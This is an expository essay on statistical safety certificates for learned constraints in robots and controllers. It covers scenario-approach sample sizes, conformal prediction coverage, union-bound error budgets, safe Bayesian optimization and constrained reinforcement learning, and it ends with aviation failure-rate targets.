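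The rule also applies to software. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models turn written descriptions into formal engineering models, and a checker sends back the errors until none remain. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models as the tests. The rule becomes impractical for very strict targets. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion runs without a failure.

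The team also has to decide on the number of trials in advance. If a trial fails and the team starts counting again with the same system, it will eventually get 2,995 clean trials in a row, however bad the system is.

At 95% confidence, a program that breaks its limit too often has at most a 5% chance, called δ, of passing the test. The probability that a certificate is false can be much higher. Suppose a company tests 100 control programs, of which ninety break their limit on slightly more than 0.1% of cases and ten never break it. On average 4.5 of the bad programs pass, along with all ten good ones, so about 31% of the certificates are false. Estimating that probability for an error budget requires either some knowledge of the programs before the test or a δ so small that this knowledge hardly matters. If δ were one in a million, the company would expect 0.00009 false certificates alongside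 the ten true ones, but it would have to run 13,809 trials per program instead of 2,995.

### Fitting a limit to the sample

Clean trials test a limit that engineers have already chosen. If they use the same data to choose the limit, it will look safer than it is, because they picked it to suit those cases. The scenario approach corrects for this. Engineers draw N random cases, called scenarios, and an optimizer finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint in all of them. The theory bounds how often that solution will violate the constraint in new cases.

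The standard version needs a convex problem, which roughly means that any blend of two permissible solutions is also permissible. In such a problem with *d* adjustable numbers, at most *d* scenarios determine the solution, and removing all the others would not change it. The remaining scenarios therefore work much like a test on fresh cases. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *d*) as a sufficient sample size.

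Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, apply this to systems whose workings nobody knows. They fit a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. In one time step the number may shrink by at most a fixed factor, so it can't go from positive to negative, and a system that obeys the rule can't leave the safe region. The engineers record N transitions, each consisting of a state and the state that followed, and the optimizer adjusts the function to obey the rule in all of them. Their sample size is

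N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of coefficients in the barrier function. The extra 1 is for a slack variable, which measures how far the function falls short of the rule in the worst transition. The procedure issues a certificate only if the slack is zero.

For ε = 0.01, δ = one in a million and m = 10, the engineers need 4,964 transitions. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.82. Adding 11 gives 24.82, and multiplying by 200 gives 4,963.1, which is rounded up.

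Fixing the limit before collecting any data would have let 1,375 clean trials support the same ε and δ. The procedure needs more because it chooses the limit and tests it with the same data. The extra trials look unnecessary here, because a barrier function with all its coefficients at zero satisfies the rule whenever no recorded transition leaves the safe region. The procedure therefore accepts in exactly the same cases as a test that only counts clean trials. The larger sample is worth collecting when the optimizer has to pick out a smaller region that is safe to start from, as in the group's later work.

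### Why δ is cheap and ε is not

The sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in direct proportion to 1/ε. For m = 10, the formula gives these numbers of transitions.

| Violation rate ε | δ = 5% | δ = one in a million | δ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,800 | 4,964 | 6,345 |
| 0.1% | 27,992 | 49,632 | 63,447 |
| 0.01% | 279,915 | 496,311 | 634,466 |

Lowering δ from one in a million to one in a billion takes 28% more data, while making ε a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times more. At one transition per minute, recording 4,964 transitions would take about three and a half days. Recording enough for an ε of one in a million, with the same δ, would take 94 years.

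So a team can make δ negligible for every limit it certifies. To keep the total for the warehouse robot's 200 limits within one in a million by the union bound, it would give each limit a δ of one in 200 million, which raises the sample for each from 4,964 to 6,023. The statement "this limit has a violation rate of at most 1%" is then a good candidate for promotion, provided that the samples really were independent and came from the conditions of use. (A tiny δ covers bad luck in sampling and nothing else.)

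The certificate doesn't support the claim that the robot never breaks this limit, not even as a claim that is probably true. Even if the certificate is true, the robot may break the limit in one case in 100, and a planner that treats the limit as a fact leaves those cases out.

A certificate can have high confidence and still allow a high probability of violation, as Prashant and Easwaran (2026) show in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. They certified controllers that had learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a cart and to walk a simulated four-legged robot. After extra training in the situations where the first bounds were loosest, they bounded the violation probability between 10% and 15% for the cart and between 9% and 18% for the walker, using 1,000 sampled runs and δ at 0.001 (99.9% confidence). Before that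 training, the upper bounds were 48% and 41%. Somebody who heard only "99.9% confidence" would probably picture a much safer robot. The bounds also assume that runs during training are representative of runs in deployment. The paper calls this assumption trivial, but its introduction lists the difference between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

Although δ is easy to make small, people do miscount it. Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for using the full confidence allowance at each of several stages of an analysis. The chance that some stage goes wrong may then exceed the stated δ. They also correct a published theorem whose proof used the same samples at two levels of a nested guarantee. Their version draws fresh samples for the inner level.

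When a task requires a very small ε, the practical approach is usually to prove part of the claim and sample the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that formal reasoning has shown to be correct except in a leftover region of inputs. If inputs fall in that region with probability *w* and the program fails there with probability *p*, the total failure rate is *wp*. If the region receives one input in a million, *p* can be as high as one in a thousand and the total failure rate will still be only one in a billion. About 3,000 failure-free runs inside the region then give the same assurance as three billion runs on inputs from the full distribution, if the engineers know *w* and can generate inputs from the region.

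### Conformal prediction and the average case

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the output of any predictive model. Suppose a model predicts a robot's stopping distance from its speed and load. The team makes 99 further test stops and records how far off the model was each time. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 12 centimetres and the model predicts a stopping distance of 80 centimetres, the interval runs from 68 to 92 centimetres.

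There are 100 errors, including the next stop's. If nothing distinguishes the next stop from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the margin if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability. This argument works however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce very wide intervals.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under every reordering of the data. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but test stops in March followed by deliveries in August may not. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that real data often fail the condition, and that coverage can collapse when the mix of inputs shifts, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

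Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over everything the robot encounters. If nine stops in ten are on dry floors, the interval could contain the true stopping distance on every dry stop and fall below it on every wet one, and the coverage would still be 90%. A planner that treats the upper end of the interval as a safe stopping distance would then underestimate the distance whenever the floor was wet.

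*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives limits on what any method could achieve if 90% coverage were required in each situation separately, and concludes that conformal prediction can offer no nontrivial guarantee of such coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) likewise concludes that only degenerate prediction sets would meet this requirement, such as an interval that contains every possible distance. Because speed and load vary continuously, the team will almost never have tested a stop in exactly the present conditions, and without further assumptions, a stop in similar conditions proves nothing about this one.

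The team can partly fix this by calibrating wet and dry floors separately, which gives 90% for each, but it needs enough test stops on both and must know beforehand that wetness is what matters. Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that an average miss rate of at most α is enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most α/*s* on all but a share *s* of inputs. With 95% average coverage, at least 90% of inputs therefore have coverage of 50% or more. That is much less than most people would expect from a 95% interval, and the bound guarantees nothing when *s* is 5% or less.

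The bound improves if coverage varies little between inputs. In Colombo's experiments on four datasets, the estimated variance of coverage ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. If those estimates are exact, the 50% bound rises to between 58% and 70%.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a team normally calibrates only once. For that one set, the guarantee again takes the nested form. With *n* calibration cases, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ except with probability e^(−2nγ²). A team that makes 1,000 test stops and aims for 90% coverage can therefore be 99.3% confident that its coverage is at least 85%.

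### One state or every state

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prove two easily confused safety theorems in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. Both assume that engineers know exactly how the system responds to a disturbance, such as a bump or a gust. The engineers don't know how often each disturbance occurs and have only independent samples of disturbances.

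- The pointwise guarantee says that for any one state, fixed in advance, the sample will with probability 1 − δ be good enough to make the next step from that state safe with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The uniform guarantee says that with probability 1 − δ the sample will be good enough for every state in the certified region at once.

Suppose the sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misleading about any given position in the warehouse. The pointwise guarantee allows different samples to be misleading about different positions. With 1,000 positions, every possible sample could be misleading about one of them. The certificate would then always be wrong about some position, even though it would be 99.9% reliable for any position an inspector chose before sampling.

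A moving robot needs the uniform guarantee because the positions it will reach depend on disturbances and cannot be known in advance. It may drift towards exactly those states where the constraint learned from the sample is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore say that their pointwise result does not directly extend to several steps.

The uniform guarantee is stronger than the pointwise one but can require less data. For ε = 0.01, δ = one in a million and ten coefficients, the uniform guarantee needs 4,764 disturbance samples, while the pointwise one, which rests on a more general theory of learning, needs 49,072. The uniform guarantee needs fewer samples because it restricts the barrier function to a weighted sum of fixed terms. Since the engineers know the dynamics, the optimizer can also apply each sampled disturbance to every state in the safe region, for example by checking the effect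 of one gust across the whole warehouse floor. But the barrier function must handle every sampled disturbance, however extreme, so the certified region may be tiny or empty.

The group's 2025 method for unknown dynamics can't do this, so its guarantee is weaker and covers only most states. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of states in the safe region, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂. The ε in the sample-size formula is the product α₁α₂. The 4,964 transitions calculated earlier seemed to imply a 1% violation rate, but with α₁ = α₂ = 0.1 they support the claim that for at least 90% of those states, the next step is safe with probability at least 90%. Raising both figures to 99% takes 496,311 transitions.

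The paper suggests renewing this guarantee at every step as the system runs. But in its main version, the 90% is a share of the safe region's volume, not of the time the robot spends there. A loading bay that takes up 5% of the floor could lie entirely within the uncovered 10%, even if every trip begins there. The theorem would still be true, but of little use to anybody working in the bay. The proof allows any distribution, so drawing the test states from the robot's real trips would help, as long as those trips don't change afterwards.

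### One step, many steps and forever

Under the uniform guarantee, the finite-time paper shows that the system stays safe for *k* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

| Violation rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To guarantee 99% safety over those steps, the engineers would need an ε of about one in 100,000 and about 4.7 million samples. The certificate gives only a lower bound on safety, so a real robot may do far better, but the certificate doesn't justify assuming that it will.

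For any fixed ε above zero, the bound falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so no guarantee of this form can cover unlimited time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this problem by using a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They prove that a system has some chance of staying safe forever, from at least one starting state, exactly when its safe region contains such a set. Their method computes one from the dynamics, without samples. It then uses samples to certify that the system will reach the set safely within K steps, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. If K is 10 and ε is 0.1%, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 99%.

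The word "forever" therefore comes from deduction, and the data cover only the ten steps. The deduction requires the engineers to know the dynamics exactly and to know the full range of possible disturbances, and every disturbance in that range must be possible. That range seems hard to establish for a robot in a building full of people.

Trials of single steps can also support very different claims about longer tasks, depending on whether a failure erases earlier progress. To test whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task, developers sometimes divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, where the agent has failed ten times at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 failures give 97.5% confidence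 that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, they give that confidence for only ten attempts.

Both figures depend on the paper's transport assumption, that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened on the way. The test can't check this, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Suppose an attack has two stages, both of which succeed if the target has missed a security update and fail otherwise, and one target in ten has missed it. Testers who try each stage on a fresh target will measure 10% for each and multiply to get 1%. But an agent that keeps its progress on one target has a 10% chance of completing the attack in two attempts.

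### The states that nobody sampled

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of training neural networks to certify that a randomly disturbed system will reach its goal without entering an unsafe region. The first divides the whole state space into cells and bounds the network's output in each, so a certificate that passes is valid everywhere. This method works for up to five dimensions, and the five-dimensional example took almost 32 hours. The second method, the scenario approach, uses sampling instead. It took three seconds on the same example and ten seconds on a ten-dimensional one.

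The certificate's conditions may fail in a share ε of states. At δ = one in a billion, ε was 0.13% for the ten-dimensional system with 100,000 samples and 0.013% with a million. Kong and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule out such states.

The system's reported probability of reaching the goal safely is above 99.99%, provided the conditions are also met in the unsampled remainder. If they are not, the theorem doesn't limit the drop in probability to 0.13%. The certificate works by showing that a certain quantity tends to fall wherever the system goes, and a gap just outside the unsafe region, for example, could invalidate the argument for many routes that pass through it. The 99.99% figure therefore depends on promotion, in this case treating the small unsampled set as empty.

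A region with a small share of the volume can still span much of each variable's range. If the states are drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional box, a cube with 0.13% of the volume extends over 51% of the range of every variable. With ten times as many samples, the cube still extends over 41%.

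## What happens when a planner obeys learned constraints as hard limits?

A planner that treats learned constraints as hard limits ignores their uncertainty. This can still be sound if someone accounts for their combined uncertainty before planning starts. Proofs about learning algorithms usually use a "good event" for this, the event that all the estimates an algorithm relies on are correct at once.

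### Paying for the doubt once

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers have improved their evidence until the doubts about all 200 limits sum to 1%. The good event is that all 200 are correct, and by the union bound its probability is at least 99%. If it occurs, the planner's premises are true, so every route it accepts respects the true limits. If it doesn't occur, the designers assume the worst, that the robot will sooner or later take an unsafe route. Therefore

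Pr(the robot ever takes an unsafe route) ≤ Pr(at least one limit is wrong) ≤ 1%.

As long as conditions stay the same, this covers every route the robot will plan. This is the rigorous form of promotion, in which the planner treats the limits as certain in each calculation and the designers accept the 1% risk once, outside the calculations. The planner is the same as that of the robot with a doubt of 0.1% about each limit. The same argument is valid for that robot, but it gives a risk of up to 20%, and the designers would have to decide whether to accept that.

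### A rover that learns its limits as it goes

The argument is harder to make when a machine learns its limits while it works, because its estimates keep changing and its own choices determine which data it collects. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) deals with this case. Its motivating example is a rover exploring Mars. The rover has an accurate model of how its actions move it, but has to learn what reward and cost each action brings. It must collect as much reward as it can while keeping certain average costs, such as how often it enters steep ground, below set limits.

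The C-UCRL algorithm works in episodes. It begins each one by following a baseline policy for a while, which is a rule for choosing actions that is already considered safe.

1. It averages the rewards and costs observed so far for each action in each state.
2. It adds a margin to every average, which makes the rewards optimistic and the costs pessimistic.
3. It finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward whose pessimistic costs stay within the limits, and runs that policy for the rest of the episode.

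The third step treats the pessimistic costs as facts. If no true cost is higher than its pessimistic figure, every policy the algorithm chooses meets the true limits. The good event is therefore that every average is within its margin of the truth. For an action that the rover has tried N times in a given state, the margin is

√( ln(SA(m + 1)π²t³ / 3δ) / 2N ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of cost limits, t the step at which the episode began, and π the usual 3.14. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent readings between 0 and 1, bounds the chance that one such average misses by more than its margin. Zheng and Ratliff then apply the union bound four times.

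| Errors included so far | Total chance of error at most |
|---|---|
| One average, for one number of visits | 6δ / (SA(m + 1)π²t³) |
| Any number of visits from 1 to t | 6δ / (SA(m + 1)π²t²) |
| Every state and action | 6δ / ((m + 1)π²t²) |
| The reward and all m costs | 6δ / (π²t²) |
| Every episode | δ |

The visit counts need a separate bound because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of readings is fixed in advance. The rover may return to a place because its first readings there looked good, so the proof has to allow for every number of visits the rover might have made.

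The published count is slightly too low because C-UCRL calculates its averages after the baseline period. By then the rover may have tried an action more than t times, and the proof doesn't cover the extra tries. Using the later step number in the formula would fix this with almost no downside.

Covering everything at once is surprisingly cheap. Take a rover with 100 states, four actions, one cost limit and δ = 5%. At step 1,000, each average may have an error chance of only about 4 in 100 trillion. For an action with 100 readings, this gives a margin of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 95% margin for that one average alone would be 0.14. The margin is about three times as wide, although it protects 800 averages through an unlimited number of episodes. (To get back to 0.14, the rover would need between eight and nine times as many readings.)

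Zheng and Ratliff tried C-UCRL on a small problem with three states, where the average cost had to stay below 0.2. With δ set at 10%, it never broke the limit. They compared it with an algorithm that had no limit but subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward. That algorithm broke the limit when the multiplier was 1.9 and learned to stay in one state forever when it was 2.1. The best policy within the limit chooses randomly between moving and staying, and a fixed penalty couldn't produce that mixture.

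The limit is "hard" only as a bound on a long-run average, so even in the good event the rover will sometimes drive onto steep ground. The guarantee also requires a baseline policy that is actually safe and exact knowledge of how the rover moves.

### An endless sum with a finite total

The last row of the table covers infinitely many episodes. Equal shares of the budget can't achieve this, because any fixed share above zero exceeds every budget if you repeat it often enough. The shares have to shrink, and they have to shrink fast enough. Shares proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of the episode, are too generous, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so if the k-th episode receives

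6δ / (π²k²),

the total is exactly δ. With a budget of 1%, the first episode may use 0.61%, the second 0.15%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%.

C-UCRL uses the step number t in place of k. Because its episodes grow longer and begin at ever later steps, it uses less than its full δ. The standard is stricter in later episodes, but the margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of each episode's share of δ. In the example above, the margin for 100 readings rises only from 0.40 at step 1,000 to 0.51 at step 1,000,000, and by then the rover should have far more than 100 readings for most actions relevant to its task.

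The warehouse designers could use the same scheme if they don't know how many limits they will eventually add. The k-th limit gets the k-th share, and nobody has to re-examine the evidence for the earlier limits.

### Safe steps and safe runs

A planner can also check its risk separately at each step. These risks add up over a run, as they do with single-step certificates. If each step is 99.99% safe, the chance of a failure in a 1,000-step run can be as high as 10%. Using the union bound to guarantee that the whole run is 99.99% safe requires each step to be 99.99999% safe.

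The 10% is an upper limit. If one run in 10,000 starts with a broken sensor and fails at every step, while all other runs go perfectly, the chance of failure is 0.01% for each step and also 0.01% for the whole run. But the designers need evidence that failures cluster like this before they use the lower figure.

Published safety guarantees differ in whether the stated confidence applies to each trial or to the whole series. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), which concerns trying out new controller settings on a machine, guarantees safety for each trial separately. If a user asked for 99% confidence per trial, the risk of at least one unsafe trial in 30 could be as high as 30%. Other methods for the same task guarantee all the trials jointly, so 99% confidence would cover the whole series.

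### How a planner finds the loose limits

A planner searches for plans that score well, and a wrongly loose limit makes a plan appear to score well. The planner's choices are therefore related to the errors, although we have assumed so far that they are not.

Suppose there are 100 routes to the loading bay, each with its own learned speed limit. Every route would take 60 seconds at its true limit. Each learned limit has a 0.1% chance of being too high, which would make its route appear to take 55 seconds. The planner picks the fastest route, so it picks a bad one whenever one exists. The chance of that is up to 10% (9.5% if the errors are independent), even though each route was certified at 99.9%. If the planner had picked a route at random, the risk would have been 0.1%.

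Limits that are too low don't balance this out, because they make their routes look slow and the planner avoids them. The search therefore screens out the harmless errors and keeps the dangerous ones. The effect is weaker if the routes differ a lot in length and a wrong limit changes their times only slightly, because the planner will usually pick the route that really is shortest.

As with any certificate, a careful designer would revise the 0.1% after seeing the results. If one route looks five seconds faster than 99 others that are all alike, that is evidence of a faulty limit, and the doubt about that route should be far higher than 0.1%.

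One remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. With 100 routes, the designers could require a doubt of 0.001% for each, which keeps the risk within 0.1% whichever one the planner picks. This becomes difficult with millions of candidates, but the designers can often bound the parts instead. The robot's 200 limits may combine into millions of routes, but the planner can wrongly accept a route only if at least one limit is wrong, so the good event for the limits covers all the routes. C-UCRL has the same protection. The average cost of any policy is a weighted average of the same estimated costs, so one good event covers infinitely many policies, and under that event the search can't wrongly accept an unsafe one.

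### Choosing and certifying with the same data

The same problem arises when a team picks a plan because it did well in tests and then uses those tests as evidence that it is safe. Suppose a team has 100 control programs, each of which breaks its limit on 1.5% of trips, and gives each program 300 test trips. A given program has a 1.1% chance of completing them without a violation, but there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 100 does. If one does, the team picks it. Because 300 clean trips support a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the team certifies that the program's rate is below 1%, when it is actually 1.5%.

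Testing the winner on fresh data solves this. If the team runs it on another 300 trips, it again has a 1.1% chance of a clean record, regardless of its earlier luck. But if the winner fails and the team moves on to the runner-up, then to the next program, it is selecting again and should give each new attempt a share of the error budget. The shrinking shares work here too.

Alternatively, the team can make the first test strict enough for all 100 programs together. Each program's test then needs an error chance of 0.05%, which takes 757 clean trips instead of about 300. The total is 75,700 trips, compared with 30,300 for the two-stage test. The scenario approach from the previous section also gives a bound that holds for all candidates at once, because its sample size accounts for the optimizer's freedom to choose among them.

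Neither remedy helps much if the trials are dangerous. A team tuning a flying drone's controller can't try 100 settings and discard the ones that make it crash.

### Tuning a machine without breaking it

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a popular algorithm for this problem. It is a type of Bayesian optimization, which searches for a machine's best setting in few trials. Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model to predict the performance of every setting, including untried ones, with an uncertainty for each prediction. SafeOpt also requires that performance never fall below a threshold, even during the search. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

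1. The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. The model draws a band around its predictions, with a half-width of β standard deviations.
3. A new setting counts as safe if the lower edge of the band at a setting already accepted as safe, minus the most that performance could drop over the distance between them, is still above the threshold.
4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might open up new safe ones, the algorithm tries the one with the widest band. It then updates the model and repeats the process.

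The good event is that the true performance lies inside the band at every setting and after every trial. If this event holds, no trial is unsafe. The theory gives a β for which it holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced that β with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4. The early theoretical bounds were so wide that they could stop the search altogether. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applied the method to robots, illustrates it with a band of two standard deviations. That band may provide 95% confidence at a single setting if the model is right, but SafeOpt looks for settings near the edge of what is permitted, so the band has to hold at every setting at once.

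To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial performance curve, each time from a random safe start. They repeated the experiment with a modern version of the theoretical β, setting δ to 1%.

| Width of the band | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical β, correct norm | 0 |
| Theoretical β, norm set too low | 1,338 |

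In a separate test with 100 random curves and 10,000 data sets for each, the two-standard-deviation band missed part of the curve in an average of 2,727 data sets per curve. The standard deviation across curves was 3,882, so the band must have failed very often for some curves and hardly ever for others. A user with only one machine can't tell which kind of curve that machine has.

The last row of the table is more troubling because the theoretical β requires an upper bound on the curve's norm, which roughly measures how much rapid variation the curve contains. Mathematicians understand this norm well, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) know of no way to derive a bound on it from what engineers usually know about their machines. A very high guess makes the band so wide that the search gets stuck. The user can't find a good value by experiment either, because the experiments would already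 have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that as long as safety depends on such a bound, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

Their own alternative, LoSBO, leaves the statistical model out of the safety check. It needs only limits on the measurement noise and on how steeply performance can change. Suppose performance must be at least 50, a trial measured 70, the noise is at most 5, and performance changes by at most 3 per unit of the setting. Then every setting within 5 units of the one tried is safe, because 70 − 5 − 3 × 5 = 50. If both limits are right, these settings are certain to be safe, and the user can adjust β freely to speed up the search. LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best setting, although it did well in the group's experiments.

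LoSBO still relies on promotion. If performance can actually change by 6 per unit, a setting 5 units away might score only 35. But an engineer can understand what "at most 3 per unit" means and argue about whether it is true, which is hardly possible with the norm.

### What became of SafeOpt

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm but estimate it from data. At every trial, their algorithm generates many random curves that fit the measurements so far and takes its estimate from the upper end of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 artificial curves, it underestimated the norm only twice. They also tested SafeOpt on a curve whose true norm was 5. With a guess of 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials, and with a guess of 25, it failed to find the best setting in the trials available. The new algorithm found the best setting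 and stayed safe. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

The guarantee from Tokmak and colleagues covers all trials jointly. With the values they chose for their experiments, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, at 99% confidence. Few people would accept that figure for a machine that could injure somebody, although users can choose stricter values. The proof also assumes that the norm of the true curve comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody can sample from the true curve's distribution, so this assumption is a prior belief about the curve. The user no longer has to guess the norm, but must assume that the random curves resemble the true one.

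Other recent work leaves this problem unsolved or addresses a different part of it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends SafeOpt to more general kinds of measurement noise. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires a robot to be safe in every learning episode, but its theory still assumes a known bound on the norm. A survey of the field, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), acknowledges that rules of thumb for the band often invalidate the guarantees, but says they may still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour. That seems fair for a laboratory robot that can survive a few crashes, but it doesn't justify assigning the resulting settings a confidence of 1 − δ in a safety argument.

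### What it costs never to break the limit

The successors of C-UCRL have removed its most restrictive assumption, that the machine knows how its actions move it around. They measure the performance lost to safety as regret, the total loss compared with the best permitted policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the limits to hold in every episode whenever one common good event occurs. The machine starts with a known safe policy that meets every limit by a margin of at least d. Until it has enough data about a new policy, it tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to run the new policy or the safe one.

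Suppose the limit on the expected cost per episode is 10, the safe policy costs at most 8, and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 14. The machine then runs the safe policy with probability (14 − 10)/(14 − 8), or two thirds. The expected cost is at most ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10. If the safe policy cost 9.9, the machine would have to run it 97.6% of the time and would learn very slowly.

This example also shows that a "hard" limit may hold only on average over the coin toss, rather than in each episode. One time in three, the machine runs a policy whose expected cost could be 14. That is acceptable if the cost is electricity, but a warehouse that counted collisions this way would permit some dangerous trips.

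Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm first looks for a policy with a margin close to the largest possible, ρ, and stays within the limits while it looks. Over T episodes, its regret grows as √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), whereas their improved analysis of an earlier algorithm gives √T/d. For a million episodes, with d = 0.1 and ρ = 2, these expressions come to 505 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, so some loss is unavoidable when a planner starts with little room for error. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) achieves zero violations in every episode for large problems with a linear structure, and its algorithm falls back on its safe policy a number of times that grows only logarithmically.

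*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to every decision, so a step well under the limit can't make up for one that exceeds it. An action counts as safe only if its own mean cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. An aisle that is harmless in itself is therefore unsafe if the robot may get trapped at the end of it. The method doesn't need a known safe policy to start with, but it may break the limit while it learns, and the theory bounds only the total violation. This total grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the early episodes can still be the worst. The choice between these methods depends on whether a team already has a safe policy and whether it can tolerate violations during training.

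### Planning with the doubt left in

Chou, Ozay and Berenson's planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible constraints instead of treating the likely ones as certain. It first finds every constraint under which the expert demonstrations would have been close to optimal. In their experiments, it treats all of these as equally likely, so the probability that a route is safe is the share of them that the route satisfies. When the robot bumps into something, or passes through a gap without contact, the planner rules out the constraints that conflict with this and plans again.

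Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone carrying a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, with one demonstration to learn from. No route could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit, so a planner that required certainty would have found no route. Their planner, which looked for the route most likely to be safe, broke an average of 0.54 constraints per task. A planner that enforced a random sample of the possible constraints, adding more until no route was left, broke 1.30. An optimistic planner, which avoided only what was certainly forbidden, broke 9.10.

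In a second experiment, a drone flew through a maze after five demonstrations. Here the guaranteed-safe planner did find a route, but it used almost five times as much control effort (6.29 against 1.28) as a planner that headed for gaps that were probably open and kept alternative routes ready in case they weren't. Chou and colleagues had added a rule that the drone must always be able to avoid a collision, so the lower figure did not come from accepting collisions. A planner that explored optimistically used 5.51, because it tended to fly into a likely dead end.

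These results favour keeping the uncertainty, but the test conditions suited that approach. Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the same distribution that the planner used, so its beliefs about the possibilities were correct by construction. An average of 0.54 violations is also far from safe. It was the best the planner could do in a task where certainty was impossible, and a real operator might reasonably have refused to fly.

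Keeping the uncertainty about constraints also protects against selection, provided that the distribution is right. Each route's probability of being safe already accounts for everything the robot has observed, so it remains correct for the route the planner chooses. The protection weakens when the calculation is too hard to do exactly. For a robot arm reaching around a storage rack, Chou and colleagues replaced the full distribution with 100 constraints sampled from it, and planning still took 5 to 20 minutes. A planner that searches thousands of routes may find one that satisfies all 100 sampled constraints by luck. Chou and colleagues note that plans made from samples no longer carry the guarantee.

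## How do aviation and nuclear engineers decide what may be neglected?

An airliner or a nuclear power station has many thousands of parts, and nobody can plan for every combination of their failures. Engineers in both industries must therefore decide which failures an analysis may leave out, and they have argued about how to do so for some sixty years. Their rules mostly concern hardware, but a team that treats a learned constraint as certain is making the same kind of decision.

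### One in a billion

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. They require the average probability of each such failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces this figure to the accident record of the 1970s.

1. There were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide.
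2. About 10% of them had to do with the aircraft's systems, which makes four per ten million hours.
3. Regulators wanted new designs to do better, so they set a target of less than one accident per ten million hours for all the systems together.
4. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. An equal share for each is one in a billion.

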